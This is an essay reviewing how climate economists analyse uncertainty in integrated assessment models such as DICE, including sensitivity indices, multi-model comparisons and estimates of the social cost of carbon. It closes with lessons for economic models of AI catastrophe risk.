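Climate economists have run uncertain inputs through cost-benefit models for decades, and several groups have tested their methods on DICE, the integrated assessment model that Nordhaus has revised repeatedly since 1992. Arandjelović, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024) describe its 2016 version in *Solving stochastic climate-economy models*. In this version, capital, labour and technology produce the world's output, and production emits carbon dioxide, which builds up in the air and oceans and warms the surface. Warming lowers output by roughly 0.236 percent times the square of the temperature rise, or about 2 percent at 3°C. Every five years, a planner decides how much to consume and what share of emissions to cut to maximise the discounted utility of present and future people. The model also gives the social cost of carbon, which is the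 present value of the harm from emitting one more tonne.

### Eight inputs, then fifty-one

For a 2008 study, Nordhaus picked eight inputs that earlier work had suggested were important and chose a mean and a standard deviation for each. He called these distributions judgemental and noted that other researchers would choose differently. He then raised one input at a time by one to six standard deviations. The table shows some of his results, as reproduced in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling* (Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2014), in 2005 dollars per tonne of carbon. With every input at its mean, the social cost of carbon is $28.10.

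| Input raised | By 1 standard deviation | By 2 | By 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage coefficient | $41.0 | $53.9 | $66.8 |
| Climate sensitivity (eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles) | $38.1 | $46.4 | $53.5 |
| Productivity growth | $36.1 | $48.1 | $51.2 |
| Eventual world population | $32.1 | $35.9 | $39.4 |
| Cost of a carbon-free replacement for all fossil fuels | $28.1 | $28.1 | $28.1 |

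Damage always ranks first, but productivity growth ranks above climate sensitivity at two standard deviations and below it again at three. Raising productivity growth by four standard deviations multiplies emissions in 2105 more than fivefold, but raising it by six increases them by only 29 percent, probably because such an economy uses up its fossil fuels early.

The last row of the table is the most misleading. When Anderson and colleagues varied all eight inputs together, the interaction between productivity growth and the cost of the carbon-free technology affected the social cost of carbon more than any other interaction. A tornado chart would have shown a bar of zero length for the technology's cost. The Sobol indices for pairs of inputs added up to 0.42 for the social cost of carbon and 0.61 for emissions in 2105.

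Anderson and colleagues then checked whether Nordhaus had picked the right eight inputs. They varied all 51 of the model's inputs at once over 10,000 runs, drawing each uniformly from within 10 percent of its usual value, and ranked them by the delta index. None of Nordhaus's eight ranked first for any of the five results they examined. The responsiveness of output to capital mattered most for the social cost of carbon, and the exponent on temperature in the model's damage equation mattered most for the carbon tax. Risk aversion was by far the most important input for welfare.

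This does not show that Nordhaus chose badly, because equal percentage ranges treat every input as equally uncertain. A uniform distribution within 10 percent of the mean has a standard deviation of about 6 percent of the mean, whereas Nordhaus used 37 percent for climate sensitivity and 46 percent for the damage coefficient. Economists can estimate from statistics how output responds to capital, so a 10 percent range may exaggerate their uncertainty about it. Anderson and colleagues got consistent results with ranges of 5 and 20 percent, but these also gave every input the same relative width. The exercise is more useful for finding neglected inputs. It drew attention to the exponent in the damage formula, which Nordhaus had held fixed and which Crost and Traeger found could raise the best carbon tax considerably.

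### Six models with the same inputs

All of these runs used one model. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018) ran the same distributions for three inputs through six models: DICE, FUND, GCAM, IGSM, MERGE and WITCH.

- **Population growth** to 2100 had a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points a year, based on demographers' projections.
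- **Growth in output per person** had a standard deviation of 1.12 points a year, based on a survey that 13 economists completed.
- **Climate sensitivity** followed a distribution fitted to a study that combined several kinds of evidence.

Some of the models are too slow to run a million times, so the teams divided the work.

1. Each team ran its own model with five values of each input, centred on its usual assumptions. That made 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 runs.
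2. The researchers fitted a quadratic formula, including interactions, to each model's results. For temperature in 2100, the formulas explained more than 99.5 percent of the variance.
3. They drew a million sets of inputs and put them through the formulas instead of the models.

To test this shortcut, they also ran FUND itself a million times. For most results, the shortcut's average error was 0.3 percent for the mean and 1.2 percent for the standard deviation. For climate damage, the error was 7 percent for the mean and 44 percent for the standard deviation. The grid reached only the 83rd percentile of economic growth, so the formulas had to extrapolate for faster growth.

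Uncertainty about productivity growth had much more influence than the other two inputs in most cases. Gillingham and colleagues also conclude that uncertainty about the inputs appears to matter more than differences between the models, and their temperature figures support this. The models' median estimates of warming by 2100 range from 3.6 to 4.2°C, while the standard deviation within a typical model is 0.91°C. Differences between the medians could therefore account for at most about a tenth of the total variance.

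Only DICE, FUND and WITCH calculate the social cost of carbon, and FUND's estimates are about a tenth of those from the other two. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that differences between the models account for around half of the variance in these estimates. Much of the gap comes from the damage formulas, which the study did not vary because half of its models have none. The study's main conclusion is therefore weakest for the social cost of carbon, which governments use to set climate policy.

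The six models' temperature projections are also not independent. Their developers had compared baselines for years in joint exercises, and all six models assume a climate sensitivity close to 3°C. The projections differ more in extreme cases, where the 99th percentile of warming ranges from 5.6°C in WITCH to 7.2°C in MERGE.

### When several distributions are plausible

Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke (2017), in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions*, tested whether the ranking of inputs by importance stays the same when their distributions change. They started from Nordhaus's eight inputs from 2008 and made 18 alternative sets of distributions by halving standard deviations or raising them by a fifth, either for one input at a time or for all eight together. They call an input robustly the most important if its lowest first-order index across all the sets is higher than any other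 input's highest.

Climate sensitivity passed this test for temperature in 2100. The cost of the carbon-free technology ranked second in 16 of the 19 sets, and population ranked second in the other three. The first-order indices added up to between 0.92 and 0.96, so interactions mattered little for this result.

Productivity growth ranked seventh of eight inputs every time, although it had ranked first in most of the six-model results. The width of the distributions partly explains the difference. Nordhaus's 2008 standard deviation for productivity growth was 0.4 points a year, which adds or subtracts roughly 0.6 points of growth in output per person once capital has adjusted. The survey of economists implied almost twice as much. None of the 19 sets included a spread that wide, and all of them kept the same means. Disputes about AI are mostly about the mean, which this kind of test would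 not vary.

### Shocks that last and shocks that cancel

Nordhaus returned to the subject in 2018 with five uncertain inputs. He divided each input's distribution into fifths and used the average of each fifth, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. This keeps the number of runs manageable but cuts off the tails. For a normally distributed input, the highest value used is only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean.

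Arandjelović and colleagues kept the same five inputs but used continuous distributions, trimmed at the extremes. Their planner also must choose each policy before knowing how fast productivity will grow next. They trained neural networks to estimate the value of each possible future state, which took up to 18 hours on a 64-core machine. The table gives their first-order Sobol indices, with the total-order indices in brackets.

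| Result | Productivity growth | Climate sensitivity | Damage coefficient | Carbon cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social cost of carbon, 2020 | 0% (0%) | 37% (42%) | 55% (61%) | 3% (3%) |
| Temperature, 2100 | 1% (2%) | 62% (64%) | 13% (14%) | 21% (21%) |
| Emissions, 2100 | 4% (10%) | 40% (49%) | 44% (53%) | 2% (2%) |
| Output, 2100 | 100% (100%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

The fifth input, the rate at which the economy becomes less carbon-intensive, never accounts for more than about 1 percent. Interactions become more important over time. For emissions, the first-order indices sum to more than 95 percent in 2020 but less than 40 percent in 2150.

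In Arandjelović and colleagues' model, productivity growth has almost no effect on temperature, even though its standard deviation is about 1.12 points a year, as in the six-model study. In the six-model study, a fast-growing economy keeps growing fast for 90 years. Arandjelović and colleagues redraw the growth rate every five years, so fast and slow periods largely cancel out. As a result, the standard deviation of output in 2100 is 24 percent of its mean, compared with 98 percent in the six-model study. Their planner can also cut emissions more when growth is fast, whereas the six-model study assumes very limited climate policy.

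However, the planner knows three of the five uncertain values in every run, because the method treats climate sensitivity, the damage coefficient and the carbon cycle as part of the state on which each decision depends. That knowledge is why the damage coefficient affects emissions so much.

### One policy for 31 climate models

A government has to choose a policy without knowing which climate model is right. Römer, Huang and Römer (2025) study this choice in *Using CMIP6 temperature emulators for optimal climate policy under model uncertainty*. They built fast approximations of 31 large climate models and connected each one to a version of the DICE model's economy.

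If the planner knew which model was right, the best date for cutting industrial emissions to zero would fall between 2050 and 2120, depending on the model. A planner who gives all 31 models equal weight and must commit to a single path should reach zero in 2075. Zero emissions by then is optimal in only 30 percent of the models taken separately, but the planner should still act that early because the harm from acting too late in a very hot world outweighs the cost of acting too early in a mild one.

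Römer and colleagues also consider a planner who distrusts the equal weights and gives more weight to the models with the worst outcomes. In the most cautious case they test, emissions reach zero by 2060. But if the planner first weights the models by how well they reproduce temperatures since 1900, the hottest models get little weight, and this caution has a strong effect only in the most cautious case.

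Other decision rules give different answers. In *Climate Policies Under Climate Model Uncertainty*, Rezai and van der Ploeg (2017) put the climate components of DICE, FUND and PAGE into one simple economy and added a sceptic's model in which emissions cause no warming, a view that almost no climate scientist holds. A planner who prepares for the worst case should adopt the carbon price that suits DICE, the most responsive of the four models in this set-up. A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret should follow either PAGE or FUND, depending on whether the sceptic's model is included.

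### The social cost of carbon as a distribution

Official estimates took longer to include this much uncertainty. In 2013, a US government working group used three models but gave them a common distribution for only one input, climate sensitivity. Gillingham and colleagues report that the group's mean estimate of the social cost of carbon dioxide for 2015 was $38 per tonne, and the 95th percentile was $109.

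Rennert and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO2*, sampled population, economic growth, emissions, the climate's response and damages jointly. With a near-term discount rate of 2 percent, the mean social cost was $185 a tonne of CO2, and 90 percent of the draws fell between $44 and $413. In a separate result using a 3 percent rate, the mean was $80.

### Pindyck's criticism

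The MIT economist Robert Pindyck argued in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that integrated assessment models give a misleading impression of knowledge and precision. He argued that modellers can choose the discount rate almost freely, that their damage formulas have no real basis in theory or data, and that the models are almost useless for learning about catastrophic outcomes. A Monte Carlo simulation does not help if its input distributions are as arbitrary as the single guesses they replace.

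Gillingham and colleagues accept that nobody can observe long-run frequencies for the inputs to climate-economic models, so they treat the probabilities as the odds at which informed scientists would bet. Arandjelović and colleagues concede that DICE has significant limitations but use it because its equations and code are public, which is unusual among such models.

*Optimal climate policy with fat-tailed uncertainty* (De Bruin and Krishnamurthy, 2021) extends the model to include spending on adaptation and assigns probability distributions to eight inputs, many of them fat-tailed. It also bounds utility, which avoids the infinities of Weitzman's dismal theorem. Compared with the case without uncertainty, maximising expected welfare justifies more emission cuts and more adaptation, whereas averaging the best policies from separate runs would suggest less of both. Damages and climate sensitivity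 again matter most.

These replies deal with hidden assumptions better than with missing evidence. In his 2018 study, Nordhaus gave the damage coefficient a mean of 0.236 percent and a standard deviation of 0.118. Römer and colleagues use 0.74 percent, which comes from a 2017 review of damage estimates and includes an allowance for harm outside markets. That is more than four standard deviations above Nordhaus's mean, and under his distribution a value that high has a probability of about 1 in 100,000. If the newer figure is even roughly right, his simulations almost entirely excluded the true value, and Pindyck's complaint about false precision was fair for this input.

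Pindyck's objection does not show that unaided judgement would do better. Someone who sets a carbon tax without a model still has to guess how much damage warming will do, and others will find that guess harder to inspect.

### What carries over to AI

Climate economists borrowed many of their tools for analyzing uncertainty. According to Resources' *Why the Climate Problem Requires a New Generation of Uncertainty Analysis*, investment by the nuclear sector drove most of the development of these methods. Economists who study AI could borrow the six-model study's common protocol. They would need only an agreed set of inputs, without a grid or fitted formulas, because the models these economists use are small enough to run millions of times.

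Agreeing on a common value of life, for example, would probably have shown before publication that Growiec and Prettner's results depend on an unusual one. At γ = 2, their largest acceptable risk is 0.001 percent, compared with 4.9 percent in Jones's richer model.

Shared code would help for the same reason. Nordhaus had published DICE, so outsiders could examine all 51 of its inputs. If more people had run Jones's spending model, they might have caught its mismatched units. Publishing full distributions of results and the runs behind them would also let readers substitute their own probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 75 percent could then use the same study.

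The evidence used in climate economics is much harder to reproduce for AI. Scientists estimate climate sensitivity from modern temperature records, ice ages and volcanic eruptions. The economists' growth forecasts were opinions, but Gillingham and colleagues could compare them with a statistical forecast based on historical data, and the two agreed closely. Römer and colleagues could check all 31 of their models against the record of the past century and so reduce their planner's dependence on the hottest ones. An analyst of AI has no such record and must weight models equally or by personal judgement. With equal weights in their study, the planner's degree of caution made the most difference to the advice.

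Climate damage in these models also rises smoothly with temperature, which is why a quadratic formula fitted to 125 runs could replace a whole model. A quadratic would also work for D, the net value of racing, because D contains only p, b and their product. It would fit Jones's best safety budget poorly, because that budget stays at zero until the risk crosses a threshold and then rises quickly. The fitted curve would blur the threshold, which is where the advice changes. Gradual damage also gives governments time to correct a bad estimate, which extinction does not.

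Finally, models can be compared only if they answer similar questions with similar inputs, as the six climate teams had done for years. Economists who study AI catastrophe ask when to stop, how much to spend on safety, how long to wait or what rival firms will do, and most of these questions have only one or two models.
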